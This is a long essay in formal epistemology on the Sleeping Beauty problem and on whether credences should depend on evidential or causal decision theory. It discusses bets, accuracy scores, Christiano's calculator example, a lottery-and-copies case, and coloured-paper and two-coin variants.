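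Briggs has a partial answer if Beauty calculates with the credences she has on waking. A thirder who follows EDT and adds up her errors expects a total of 1/3 × (1 − h)² + 2/3 × 2h², which is lowest at h = 1/5. If she moves to 1/5, the same calculation gives 1/9, and she never settles on a credence between 0 and 1. This is the same double counting that made her accept Briggs's bets. Averaging the errors instead of adding them prevents it, so a follower of EDT does have a reason to average.

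But if Beauty started with a credence of 1/3, averaging alone would give her no reason to change it. She gets 1/2 only if she weights each world by B(W), which ignores where in it she might be. Adding scores with those weights gives each tails awakening the full 1/2 assigned to its world, as the Thirder Rule does. Whether Beauty should start from those weights is very close to what thirders and halfers disagree about, so the scores do less to settle the dispute than they seem to. Kim also argues that some other set of credences beats the halfer's on average accuracy whatever the objective chances now are, and that none beats the thirder's in this way. If Kim is right, followers of EDT lose this argument for 1/2.

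The pairing also requires a rule about whose errors count. In a variant by Kierland and Monton, God tosses a coin and, on tails, creates an exact duplicate of Beauty on an exact duplicate of Earth. They think she should answer 1/2, because nobody should make her own beliefs less accurate to make someone else's more accurate. Under Briggs's rules, a follower of CDT must answer 1/3, since she might be in the duplicate's place. Kierland and Monton do allow one reason for 1/3, which they regard as ethical. If Beauty and her duplicate were going to suffer pain in proportion to their inaccuracy, a utilitarian planning on Sunday would choose the credence that minimised their total pain. They think it unsurprising that this reason conflicts with the epistemic reason for 1/2.

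Builes uses the same variant to argue for averaging in general. He starts from the view that what a person should believe at a time must not depend on which earlier or later people are identical to her. Averaging meets this condition, but adding up only one's own errors violates it, because it treats a second awakening differently from a duplicate. Builes makes this argument without mentioning choice. If the argument works, followers of CDT should also answer 1/2, and the answer no longer depends on decision theory.

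### An undecided agent without bets

Suppose, however, that Briggs is right about both pairings. Beauty, with weight p on EDT, could then mix the two measures in proportion to her confidence and minimise

½(1 − h)² + ½ × (2 − p)h².

This gives h = 1/(3 − p). At p = 0.5, her credence should be 0.4, compared with the 3/7 needed to avoid a sure loss and the 5/12 given by the plain average of the two pure answers.

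All three figures come from one calculation with different exchange rates between average and total inaccuracy. Beauty's credence is 0.4 if a unit of average inaccuracy counts the same as a unit of total inaccuracy, 5/12 if it counts for one and a half units, and 3/7 if it counts for two. Counting the units equally seems natural because the two measures agree about the error on heads, but counting a dollar as a dollar also seemed natural for the bets. Beauty cannot do both, so she must either accept a credence that is less accurate by her own mixed measure or leave herself open to a sure loss.

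With two awakenings the difference is only about 0.03. If tails means a thousand awakenings, the mixed measure gives 1/(1,001 − 999p), which is about 0.002 at p = 0.5, whereas the bets required 0.334. Extra awakenings raise the stakes under EDT when Beauty bets, but under CDT when she scores her beliefs, because only followers of CDT add up the errors. An even split between the theories therefore leaves her nearly certain of tails if she uses the scores, but giving heads about a one-in-three chance if she uses the bets. A defender of tracking can still say that a follower of each theory has a definite credence, but setting beliefs by one's confidence in each theory does not yet determine a credence for anyone who is unsure between them.

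The dependence on decision theory weakens as the experiment is repeated. The Alignment Forum post considers a Beauty who goes through it many times, with a new toss each week and no memory of earlier awakenings. If she averages over all the awakenings in a possible world, her best credence that this week's coin landed heads is 1/2 for one run, 5/12 for two, and approaches 1/3 as the runs increase. In a long series, nearly every likely world contains about the same number of awakenings, so it hardly matters whether she adds or averages. (If she averages within each week first, the answer stays at 1/2.) A follower of EDT who expected a long series would therefore come to agree with a follower of CDT while still accepting EDT.

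### Beliefs that affect what is true

Beauty's credence has no influence on the coin. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves considers people whose beliefs do affect, or are evidence about, the facts they are trying to get right. One of her cases is an epistemic version of Newcomb's problem.

Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague is guilty of embezzlement. The colleague is very good at predicting what she will believe and has had the chance to tamper with some files. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, then with probability x he set up a process that negates every statement in the files if a fair coin lands heads. Charlie has now read the files. She knows that each statement is true if he left the files alone and has an even chance of being true if he set up the process.

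Suppose there are ten statements and Charlie wants the lowest total Brier score. If she is certain of his guilt, she is right about it, but her certainty is evidence that he tampered with the files. Her best credence in each statement is then 1/2, which adds 0.25 to her score each time, for a total of 2.5. If she is certain of his innocence, that error adds 1 to her score, but she can expect the files to be intact, so she believes all ten statements and her total stays at 1. Under EDT, she should therefore believe that he is innocent. Under CDT, she should reason that he has already either tampered with the files or left them alone, and that believing the truth about his guilt lowers her score in either case.

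This is a second domain in which CDT and EDT recommend different beliefs, and it involves no uncertainty about who one is or what time it is. It also produces tracking, because if Charlie averages the theories and gives EDT more than about 0.63 of the weight, her best credence in her colleague's guilt is 0, whatever she currently thinks about the files. Her case is a candidate for the other domain that DiGiovanni could not think of, but it gives a defender of tracking little support, because Charlie has conclusive evidence of guilt and most people would say that she should believe her colleague is guilty.

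Greaves's case of the epistemic imps shows that this problem is not specific to EDT. Emily is walking in a garden and plainly sees a child playing. In a summerhouse nearby are ten more children, who can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. If she believes her eyes, that probability is 1/2, and her expected penalty for inaccuracy about the ten children is 2.5. If she becomes certain that no child is in front of her, all ten will come out. She can predict this with certainty, so her only penalty is 1 point for denying what she sees. Her belief causes the children's behaviour, so CDT and EDT agree that she should deny that the child is there.

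Greaves finds that a variant of the causal theory deals well with most of her puzzles. But none of the theories she considers gives the intuitive verdict on cases like Emily's, which is that a rational person does not adopt one belief she can see to be false in order to gain ten true ones. Greaves takes this to support the view that maximising accuracy is fundamentally different from being epistemically rational in the ordinary sense.

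Briggs can reply that Beauty does not give up accuracy on one question to gain it on others. She has only one question to answer, and the only issue is how to count her answer when she gives it twice. That difference is real, and Greaves's result does not refute the accuracy argument for the pairing, but it does remove one reason to trust it. Accuracy was appealing because it looked like a purely epistemic aim, free of the practical considerations that come with bets. If choosing the best means to that aim can lead Emily to disbelieve what she sees, then a credence in heads that Beauty reaches in the same way needs further support from her evidence.

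### Whether earlier beliefs constrain later ones

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, also judges beliefs by their accuracy, but attributes the disagreement about Beauty to something other than decision theory. He looks for the plan that, from her perspective on Sunday, would give her the most accurate beliefs after she wakes.

If she considered only Monday, the best plan would be to wake with a credence of 1/2 in heads and certainty that it is Monday. But if the coin lands tails, the experimenters will reset her mind on Monday night, and she will have the same beliefs on Tuesday, when certainty that it is Monday would be badly wrong. Schwarz therefore holds that the assessment of the plan should weight both tails awakenings equally. When he averages them, the best plan is a credence of 1/2 in heads, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and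 Tuesday. If she is later told that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, as Lewis thought.

Schwarz defends averaging with the case of Fred, whose planet has two moons. Tonight a machine will destroy Fred's body and recreate it on the first moon. If a fair coin lands tails, it will also create a copy on the second. If accuracy is added up across copies instead of averaged, Fred should wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, anyone who gave some credence to a version of quantum mechanics in which people constantly split should grow more and more confident of it without learning anything relevant. Schwarz thinks this is wrong. He also notes that if accuracy scores are positive numbers, adding them implies that splitting into many people with poor beliefs would be epistemically better than remaining one person with good ones.

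Yet Schwarz agrees with thirders about the evidence. What Beauty knows about the set-up supports heads and tails equally on each of the two days, and being awake rules out only heads on Tuesday. Her present evidence therefore gives each of the three remaining possibilities a probability of 1/3. But Schwarz thinks a person's earlier beliefs also constrain what she should believe later, and that the best way to revise Sunday's beliefs leads to 1/2. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025) defends the general claim that one should sometimes keep a belief that earlier evidence supported even when present evidence no longer does, partly because dropping it would foreseeably make one's beliefs less accurate.

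On this diagnosis, an undecided Beauty is unsure about a norm of belief, much like the juror who is unsure how strongly a DNA match supports guilt. Her credence may understandably change when she changes her mind about that norm, whatever her confidence in EDT. This diagnosis explains why thirders and halfers have such different arguments without making either side's belief depend on a decision theory.

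Schwarz does not think the bets restore the link. He concedes that his halfer can lose money to a bookmaker, as one would expect of someone whose memory is under threat, but he describes bets that make thirders lose money too. On Sunday Beauty takes a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. At each awakening she may then say "deal". On heads this costs her $9. On tails she receives a single payment of $6, and only if she says it at both awakenings. A thirder who follows EDT values saying it at −3 + 4, or $1. So does a thirder who follows CDT and is sure that she says it at the other awakening. Both therefore accept, and lose $1 overall whether the coin lands heads or tails, whereas a halfer refuses the second bet. Briggs's proof does not cover this arrangement, because the payoff on tails depends on both choices together. The proof shows that a credence of 1/3 protects a follower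 of CDT only against certain kinds of bet.

Ackermans (2026) points out in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that Schwarz's own answer depends on details that look irrelevant. Schwarz assumes that the experimenters erase Monday's memories only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version, they erase them however the coin lands. On heads, Beauty then wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday, so her Sunday plan determines two later states of belief instead of one. Averaging over the two states halves the weight of Monday on heads, and when she wakes on Monday, her credence in heads is 1/3. In Elga's version, where she also forgets Tuesday, it is 3/7.

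In a more extreme case from Ackermans, Beauty wakes on a million days if the coin lands tails. Her memory is wiped each time, but from the third day on she immediately learns the date. Averaging over all million awakenings gives her a credence of 0.999998 in heads on Monday. Ackermans changes the rule to average only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all these versions. But he doubts that a person planning on Sunday has any reason to discount the accuracy of some of her future beliefs. Without the discount, she would add up the accuracy of her beliefs instead of averaging it, and get 1/3. So even if the question is purely epistemic, accepting that earlier beliefs constrain later ones does not show that the answer is 1/2.

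### Beauty on Wednesday

Decision theory also re-enters Schwarz's account. When Schwarz presented an early version at a workshop in 2009, Kenny Easwaran asked what Beauty's credence in heads should be on Wednesday, after the experiment ends. The intuitive answer is 1/2. But if tails splits Beauty into a Monday self and a Tuesday self, only the Tuesday self has a successor on Wednesday. Removing the Monday self's 1/4 share of the credence leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, which suggests that her credence in heads should be 2/3.

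In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz suggests that the answer may depend on whether Beauty uses EDT or CDT to choose her plan for Wednesday. If she uses EDT, she can be sure that her credence on Wednesday will be the one she plans now, since on tails she makes the same plan on both days. She considers heads and tails equally likely, so she should plan on a credence of 1/2.

For CDT, Schwarz relies on an analogy with a bet. You give heads a credence of 1/2 and two versions of tails 1/4 each. A ticket pays $1 on heads. In one version of tails you lose the price you paid, x, and in the other you lose the price your perfect twin paid, y. Buying the ticket is worth 1/2 − 3x/4 − y/4 dollars. If you are sure your twin paid nothing, you should pay up to 67 cents, and if you are sure he paid $1, up to 33 cents. You can both settle only on a price of 50 cents. Schwarz concludes that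 CDT plausibly gives 1/2 on Wednesday too, though he is not sure how to show it directly.

A direct calculation with the Brier score supports the opposite conclusion. Let c be the credence in heads that Beauty plans to have on Wednesday. If it is Monday and the coin landed tails, her present plan will have no effect, so under CDT she can ignore that case. If she is a halfer, she minimises ½(1 − c)² + ¼c², which gives 2/3 whatever she plans on the other day. The analogy fails because you can avoid your twin's loss by declining the ticket, whereas Beauty must have some credence on Wednesday. A thirder who follows CDT replaces the halfer's 1/2 and 1/4 with 1/3 each, and the same calculation gives her 1/2.

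So both of Briggs's pairings yield the intuitive answer on Wednesday, while pairing the halfer view with CDT does not. This supports Briggs's pairings if Beauty ought to choose her Wednesday credence as she would choose an act. But she could also reach the same answer by noticing that it is Wednesday, that the coin was fair, and that she would be awake with these memories however it had landed.

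## The unreliable calculator

Belief may depend on decision theory even without Beauty's amnesia or a number of awakenings that varies with the coin. In *EDT with updating double counts*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives an example with neither, in which an agent uses a calculator to check a mathematical statement.

### One answer, two effects

The statement X might be that 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159, which means that some square number leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159. The agent has no idea whether this is true, so her credence is 1/2. Her calculator is 99 per cent reliable and errs at random the rest of the time. It displays "true", and someone offers her a bet on X. Christiano thinks she clearly should bet as if X had a probability of 99 per cent, risking up to $99 to win $1.

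He then supposes that she follows EDT and makes four assumptions. She is impartial, so she cares about the total all her copies win, not her own share. The universe is so big that many copies of her face exactly this decision. She treats uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about anything else. And she updates on what the calculator displays before she works out what each act is worth.

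Suppose the bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. Let N be the number of copies who use a calculator to check X. If X is true, 0.99N of them see "true", and if X is false, 0.01N of them do. Everyone who sees "true" reasons as she does, so her accepting is evidence that they all accept. With her credence at 0.99, accepting is worth

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N,

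or about 88 cents per copy. She accepts, and she would go on accepting until the possible loss reached $9,801. She therefore bets as if X had a probability of 99.99 per cent.

Before anyone uses a calculator, the same policy has an expected loss of about $4.50 per copy. X is as likely to be false as true, so the expected result is 0.5 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01 × $1,000. A follower of CDT with the same credence of 0.99 refuses, because she counts only her own bet, which has an expected value of $0.99 − $10, a loss of $9.01.

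The EDT calculation counts the calculator's answer twice. The answer raises the odds on X from even to 99 to 1, and also makes the winners if X is true 99 times as numerous as the losers if X is false. She therefore bets at 9,801 to 1, the square of the odds that her evidence warrants. With a 90 per cent reliable calculator, she would bet at 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The thirder who follows EDT makes the same mistake when she bets on heads as if its probability were 1/5. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists double counting among the objections it sets out to answer.

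This time the universe contains N copies of the agent whether X is true or false, and only the number who see "true" varies. The same is true of any fallible instrument in a big enough universe. The Thirder Rule gives X a credence of 0.99, as conditionalization would. The Halfer Rule leaves it at 1/2 because somebody sees "true" in either case, though it would also give 0.99 if the agent were alone in the universe. Briggs's pairing of EDT with the Halfer Rule therefore has consequences outside unusual experiments. It implies that a follower of EDT in a big universe should learn nothing about X from a very good calculator.

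### Updating as a description of the calculation

Christiano accepts something close to this. An agent who cares about everyone like her, and whose choice is evidence of theirs, has to add up what happens to all of them, and he thinks that refusing to do so basically means rejecting EDT. He therefore removes the other count. A follower of EDT should use her prior probabilities throughout and ask how much total value to expect if agents with her observations accept. In the calculator case, accepting a bet that loses $L is worth

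0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × L,

which is positive when L is below 99. She bets at 99 to 1 without ever having changed the credence of 1/2 that she put into the calculation.

Christiano argues that the usual reasons for conditionalization, which can seem too basic to give up, are already about decisions. Some count the observers across possible worlds who would have one's evidence, and others, such as Dutch book arguments, constrain the odds at which one should bet. He thinks these reasons may also constrain what an agent should expect to see next, but that they do not determine what an impartial agent should assume about the world when she adds up the value in it. He sees updating as a description of what happens inside a correct EDT calculation, not as a step that should come before it. He likewise regards causal relationships as a useful way to describe good decisions, not as something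 a follower of EDT has to begin with.

Two numbers could now be called her belief in X. Christiano notes that people often use "belief" for the odds at which someone would bet. In that sense she believes X at 99 per cent, as a follower of CDT does, and her belief doesn't depend on her decision theory. The other number, which is 1/2 for her and 0.99 for the follower of CDT, is an input to the calculation and need not be used outside it. As with Beauty, someone undecided between the theories could use a different number for each, and she would bet at 99 to 1 whatever her weight on EDT. Her credence would have to track that weight only if she had to use one credence for both theories.

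The remedy is harder to accept for people who are not impartial. Christiano imagines that someone splits into copies A and B, who live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses hers, she loses $1 and B gains $2, while B's button does nothing. As long as neither knows which copy she is, every version of EDT recommends pressing. If A then sees a letter "A" on the wall, pressing makes sense only if she cares about B. An agent who ignores the letter and presses anyway acts as though she cares about every copy of herself, including those with different evidence. Christiano therefore treats the refusal to update as partly a matter of values or identity, though he calls this the "dicier" part of his argument. Two impartial people have no such conflict, since both want the net gain of $1.

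### What tracking would require

Christiano does not discuss an agent who is unsure of EDT, but the method used for Beauty works for her too. Suppose she averages the two theories by her confidence in them and counts a dollar as a dollar under both. She is impartial, she knows N, and she is certain that everyone who sees "true" chooses as she does, while those who see "false" are offered no bet. Let c be her single credence in X after she reads the calculator. Accepting is worth c − (1 − c)L under CDT and 0.99Nc − 0.01N(1 − c)L under EDT. For the average to reach zero at L = 99, her odds on X must be

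c ÷ (1 − c) = 99 × (1 − p + 0.01pN) ÷ (1 − p + 0.99pN).

| Weight on EDT (p) | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.524 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.908 | 0.502 |
| 0.1 | 0.902 | 0.653 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent who gives EDT a 1 per cent chance of being right needs a credence of about 0.91 in X if there are a thousand copies of her. If there are a million, she needs about 0.50, the same as if the calculator had displayed nothing. With a more reliable calculator, it takes more copies to bring the credence she needs down to about 1/2, but enough copies will do so however reliable the calculator is.

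A million is also a small number by Christiano's standards. His best reason to believe in many copies is an interpretation of quantum mechanics without collapse, on which the universe constantly branches. She doesn't need to be sure of any such theory. Even if she thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that she has a million copies, and a 99 per cent chance that she has none, the expected stakes under EDT are high enough to lower the credence she needs to about 0.66.

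Philosophers already disagreed about the credence that tracking changed in Beauty's case, but nobody disputes what to conclude from a 99 per cent reliable calculator. The same reasoning applies to a thermometer or a medical test. The agent would still bet sensibly, because the huge stakes under EDT make up for her lower confidence, but she could no longer use her credence to tell a friend whether X is true.

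As before, much depends on the scale. If she values bets under EDT by the average result per copy instead of the total, N drops out. She then needs 0.9899 at p = 0.01, and even at p = 0.5 she needs 0.98. That would make tracking almost harmless for most people, but an agent who cares about the total has no obvious reason to use the average.

### Who else is choosing

Some readers of the post denied that the agent makes a mistake. One commenter argued that the number of copies who bet with her is a real consequence of her choice, so EDT is right to count it. He compared this with a case in which all the copies bet if she does, each on the answer her own calculator displays. With $10 to win and $1,000 to lose, 99 per cent of them win and 1 per cent lose, whether X is true or false. The average result is a loss of 10 cents, so EDT recommends refusing. In the original case, the copies with a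 misleading display don't bet on X when X is true, so they lose nothing and the bet really is better.

The losers have disappeared only from the worlds where X is true. In the worlds where X is false, the winners have disappeared, and everyone who bets loses $1,000. The average result at these stakes, judged beforehand, is still a loss of 5 cents per copy. The comparison does show how much depends on the other bettors, though. Another commenter thought the whole problem came from ignoring the copies who see "false", because an agent who began at even odds should expect them to behave as her mirror image.

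If agents with the opposite evidence are offered the mirror-image bet, and she thinks her choice is linked to theirs too, accepting is worth N × (0.99 − 0.01L) whether X is true or false. Her credence in X then doesn't affect the EDT calculation, and she bets at 99 to 1 even after updating. An agent undecided between the two theories needs a credence of exactly 0.99, whatever weight below 1 she gives EDT. With a million copies and p = 0.01, the credence that tracking requires is therefore 0.50 if she thinks her choice is linked only to those who share her evidence, and 0.99 if she thinks it is also linked to those with the opposite evidence. So her credence would have to depend on how closely she thinks her psychology resembles a distant stranger's, which has nothing to do with quadratic residues.

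The source of the errors also matters. The same commenter pointed out that the split into 0.99N and 0.01N depends on the kind of multiverse and on the randomness inside the calculator. If a single fault affects every copy's calculator, either all N see "true" or none do. The stakes are then equal whether X is true or false, and the double counting disappears. Even the Halfer Rule gives X a credence of 0.99 in this case, because it rules out the worlds where every calculator displays "false". A follower of EDT who accepts Briggs's pairing would therefore have to know whether distant calculators fail together before she could trust her own calculator.

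A further comment describes how computer programs might double count without following any theory of choice. In reinforcement learning, a program becomes more likely to repeat an action after a reward and less likely after a penalty. In the example, many identical programs are each rewarded according to the total that all of them earn. In each round, the bet is offered at random either to those that saw "true" or to those that saw "false". When the group with the right answer gets the offer, the gain reinforces betting in 0.99N programs. When the group with the wrong answer gets it, the total loss is larger but discourages betting in only 0.01N programs. With $1 to win and $1,000 to lose, the net reinforcement is proportional to 0.98 − 0.10, the same 0.88 as before, so the programs learn to bet and lose about $4.50 each per round on average.

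An agent who considered the whole series would do better. Accepting now is evidence that she accepts in every round, and each of the other rounds costs her an expected $4.50 per copy, which soon outweighs the 88 cents she expects to gain from this one. EDT with updating goes wrong most clearly when an agent treats her current decision as a one-off.

### The lottery ticket and the thousand copies

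Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research, offers a case in a comment on the post that he finds even less appealing. A lottery ticket costs $10 and has a 1 per cent chance of winning $100. The agent cares only about how much money one charity receives, and she can cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind. She considers a plan to buy a ticket and, if it wins, donate the $100 and then make 1,000 copies who have exactly her present evidence and are wondering whether to adopt this plan. If the ticket loses, she will make no copies.

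The ticket is worth $1, so she should give the charity her $10. But suppose she follows EDT and updates by the Thirder Rule, or SIA. If she adopts the plan, a winning world will contain 1,001 people with her evidence and a losing world only one. Her credence that the ticket wins, given that she adopts the plan, is therefore

(0.01 × 1,001) ÷ (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 ÷ 11 = 0.91.

She values the plan at $91 and buys the ticket. The copies contribute nothing to the charity and only make it likely, by her reckoning, that she is already in a world where the ticket won.

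The problem is that her choice affects how common her evidence is, and she then treats how common it is as a sign of good fortune. No payoff is counted twice, since the charity gets $100 however many copies there are. Finnveden considers the case nearly decisive against combining EDT with SIA. He later added that a related scheme, which he credits to Vivek Hebbar, also works against EDT with SSA.

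Jesse Clifton agrees that buying the ticket is a bad choice but blames EDT. In his view, EDT always picks the act that would be the best news, and the lottery makes this look especially silly. If weighting worlds by the number of copies in them also seems strange, he thinks that is a separate question from decision theory. He would rather replace EDT with a theory that evaluates what would happen if the agent chose differently. He also doesn't find the calculator bet obviously wrong.

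Replacing either EDT or the Thirder Rule is enough to make the agent refuse the ticket, so the calculation does not show which of the two is at fault. A follower of EDT who uses the Halfer Rule gives the ticket a 1 per cent chance of winning whatever she plans, and refuses it. A thirder who follows CDT also refuses it, because making copies does not cause a ticket to win. Briggs found the same with the bets on the coin.

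However, switching to another theory that counts correlated choices may not help with the calculator case. When a reader asked why the post focused on EDT, the reply was that the argument against updating applies to every non-causal decision theory, while CDT needs updating to give sensible advice in everyday cases. If so, p in the table should be an agent's total confidence in all theories that count the other copies' bets, which makes it harder to keep p negligible.

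### Learning from a proof

A comment revised in April 2026 argues that someone who stops updating on observations but still learns from reasoning faces a similar problem. Take two unrelated mathematical statements, Y1 and Y2, each with a probability of 1/2, and let X now be the claim that both are true. Half of the agent's copies try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2. Each copy succeeds if its statement is true, and none has time to try both. The agent proves Y1, so her credence in X rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

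She now considers a bet on X and assumes that everyone who has proved a statement will choose as she does. If X is true, all the copies have a proof, so they all bet and win. If X is false, only those who worked on Y1 have a proof, so half as many bet and lose. The stakes therefore look twice as high if X is true, and she will risk up to $2 to win $1. Before anyone has found a proof, however, the bet is fair only at even odds, because there is a 1/4 probability that both statements are true and everyone bets and wins, and a 1/2 probability that exactly one is true and half of them bet and lose.

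In May 2026 the author added a Dutch book. The agent accepts one bet before she starts work and another if she finds a proof.

| | Her statement is false | Both statements are true | Only her statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the proof | $0 | −$1.00 | +$1.10 |
| Bet after the proof | no bet | +$0.70 | −$1.20 |
| Total | $0 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |

The early bet favours her slightly, since the two outcomes that matter are equally likely. With the stakes doubled, the later bet is worth 0.5 × 2 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 1.20, or 10 cents. Taken together, the bets can never make her a profit, and she loses money whenever she proves something.

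The author thinks this argument is weaker than the one against learning from observations, because the lottery trick has no counterpart for proofs and people rely on imperfect instruments more often than they prove one half of a compound claim. The argument also requires the agent to see her choice as linked to the choices of people who proved a different statement. The central point of a reply under the comment is that the argument depends on whom she takes herself to be correlated with, not on whether she learned from a proof or an experiment. The argument would be the same if Y1 and Y2 were claims about cosmology and her copies made measurements.

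The two cases together show why she cannot solve the problem by choosing the right group. The table gives the longest odds at which an updating follower of EDT will bet on X.

| | Linked only to copies with her evidence | Linked also to copies with the counterpart evidence | Fair odds beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 9,801 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Proof | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

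Using the wider group corrects her bets on the calculator but makes her bets on the proof wrong. If she keeps her prior, as Christiano recommends, she gets the fair odds in all four cases. The Halfer Rule is not enough, because a proof of Y1 eliminates every world where Y1 is false and leaves her credence in X at 1/2, just as updating does. Conitzer (2015) had used links between agents in "symmetric" positions to construct Dutch books against both halfers and thirders in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*.

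Tracking fares worse here than with the calculator. A follower of EDT who is linked to the wider group would need a credence of 1/3 in X after the proof to bet at even odds. But she has just proved Y1, so X is true exactly when Y2 is. Proving Y1 would therefore require her to lower her credence in Y2, an unrelated statement, from 1/2 to 1/3. Someone with a 1 per cent weight on EDT and a thousand copies would need a credence of about 0.35.

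Christiano's remedy avoids this, but it requires a prior to go back to. One reader asked whether an agent who gives up updating may still learn mathematics and think of new hypotheses, or must keep those opinions fixed too. If learning a proof counts as updating, she may not be able to work out what her prior implies without breaking the remedy's ban on updating. Clifton describes a proposal, open-minded updatelessness, under which an agent may revise her prior when she becomes aware of new possibilities or thinks harder about how to set it, but not when she receives ordinary evidence. He also suggests that she act on her best estimate of what an ideal reasoner would recommend, but admits that it is very unclear how she should form that estimate.

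## Coloured papers and coloured rooms

Briggs's proof that each decision theory has a safe credence covers awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart. In Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty, which Briggs discusses after the proof, the awakenings differ slightly. While the researchers toss the coin, a friend of Beauty's rolls a fair die. If it lands odd, he leaves a red piece of paper where she will see it on Monday and replaces it with a blue one for Tuesday. If it lands even, the blue paper comes first. Beauty knows all this, and the die roll is independent of the coin toss.

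### An irrelevant piece of paper

On Sunday there are four possible worlds, each with a probability of 1/4.

| | Heads, odd | Heads, even | Tails, odd | Tails, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | red | blue | red | blue |
| Tuesday | asleep | asleep | blue | red |

Suppose Beauty wakes and sees red. She can rule out the world where the coin landed heads and the die even, because there she would have woken only once and seen blue. Each of the other three worlds contains one awakening with red paper. The Halfer Rule keeps their credences in proportion, so each gets 1/3, and since only one is a heads world, her credence in heads is 1/3. If she sees blue, she instead rules out the world with heads and an odd roll, and the answer is the same. The Thirder Rule also gives 1/3, because each remaining world has only one place where she might be.

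So a halfer drops from 1/2 to 1/3 on seeing the paper, whatever its colour, while a thirder stays at 1/3. Beauty could get almost the same result without the friend, as Robert Stalnaker pointed out to Briggs, by carrying a coin in her pocket and tossing it ten times whenever she wakes. The chance of getting the same sequence on both days is 1 in 1,024, so after the tosses a halfer's credence in heads should be very slightly above 1/3, whatever the sequence. Hearing a pattern of birdsong could have the same effect. The Halfer Rule therefore gives 1/2 only if the awakenings are alike in every detail Beauty notices.

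Briggs calls a rule stable if adding irrelevant detail to the description of the possible worlds doesn't change its advice. Conditionalization is stable. For example, suppose Linda thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased towards tails, and then learns from a man with a pleasant baritone voice that it is fair. Her credence in heads should be 1/2 whether or not the description includes his voice. The Thirder Rule is stable too, because a world with two awakenings has twice as many chances to contain any particular experience. The probability that Beauty sees red at some point is 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails. Seeing red therefore favours tails by 2 to 1, which is the factor a thirder had already applied for the number of awakenings.

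Briggs takes this fault in the Halfer Rule as a reason to prefer CDT to EDT, because followers of EDT who accept the arguments from bets and accuracy are committed to the rule. Briggs thinks the reason may be weak, since such cases are rare and EDT may have merits that outweigh it.

In this argument, a defect in a rule for belief counts as evidence about how to choose. This has an odd effect on someone whose beliefs track their confidence in each decision theory. If the argument lowers Beauty's weight on EDT from 0.5 to 0.4, the credence in heads that she needs falls from 0.43 to 0.41 even in the original experiment, where there is no paper. DiGiovanni, who rejects the pairing, can accept everything Briggs says about stability and blame only the Halfer Rule.

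The instability may also be harmless to someone who only wants to bet safely. Suppose Beauty thinks her choice on seeing red is evidence only about what she does when she sees red. Then she has no second choice to count if the coin lands tails, so she values bets as a follower of CDT would and needs a credence of 1/3 in heads, which the Halfer Rule gives her. But if she expects to make the same choice whatever the colour, she still has two bets to count if it lands tails. The bets Briggs devised against thirders then also work against halfers, since both give heads a credence of 1/3.

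### Two coins that match or differ

In Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015), researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday, and Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday however they land. The researchers show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the coins apart. She wakes and sees heads. What should her credence be that the two coins landed the same way?

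Conitzer thinks Beauty's credence that the coins match should obviously be 1/2, since seeing one fair coin gives her no evidence about whether the other matches it. But seeing heads rules out only tails-tails. The Halfer Rule then gives 1/3 each to heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads, so her credence in a match is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she saw tails. The Thirder Rule counts heads-heads twice, because she sees heads on both days in that case, so her credence in a match is 1/2.

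Halfers often object that thirders can foresee on Sunday that their credence will change. This appears to violate the Reflection Principle, roughly that someone who is certain what her credence will be tomorrow should have that credence today. But in the two-coin case, the principle counts against the Halfer Rule. Beauty's credence in a match is 1/2 on Sunday, although she knows it will be 1/3 on both Monday and Tuesday. The problem is worse if the researchers tell her what day it is a few minutes after showing her the coin. If it is Monday, only heads-heads and heads-tails remain, and her credence in a match rises to 1/2. It also rises to 1/2 if it is Tuesday. She knows this before they speak, and this time she has neither slept nor forgotten anything.

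A halfer could use a different rule and treat her present awakening as a random draw from all her awakenings in the actual world. This is a version of SSA with a larger reference class. The chance of drawing a heads awakening is 1 in the heads-heads world and 1/2 in each of the mixed worlds, so her credence in a match is

(1 × 1/4) ÷ (1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2.

If the researchers instead let her sleep through any day whose coin landed tails, all three chances become 1 and her credence in a match falls to 1/3. What she should believe on seeing heads would then depend on whether the researchers would have woken her to see tails. John Pittard has also shown that this kind of reasoning can lead two people with the same information to different credences.

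An answer of 1/3 can still be the useful one for a follower of EDT. Suppose Beauty may bet on a match at every awakening, and thinks her choice is linked only to awakenings where she sees the same result. She then counts the bet twice if the coins match and once if they differ. To bet at fair odds, she needs a credence of 1/3 in a match, while a follower of CDT needs 1/2. An agent who averages the theories, with weight p on EDT, needs 1/(2 + p), which is 0.4 at p = 0.5. Tracking would therefore make her believe that two fair coins are less likely to match than to differ.

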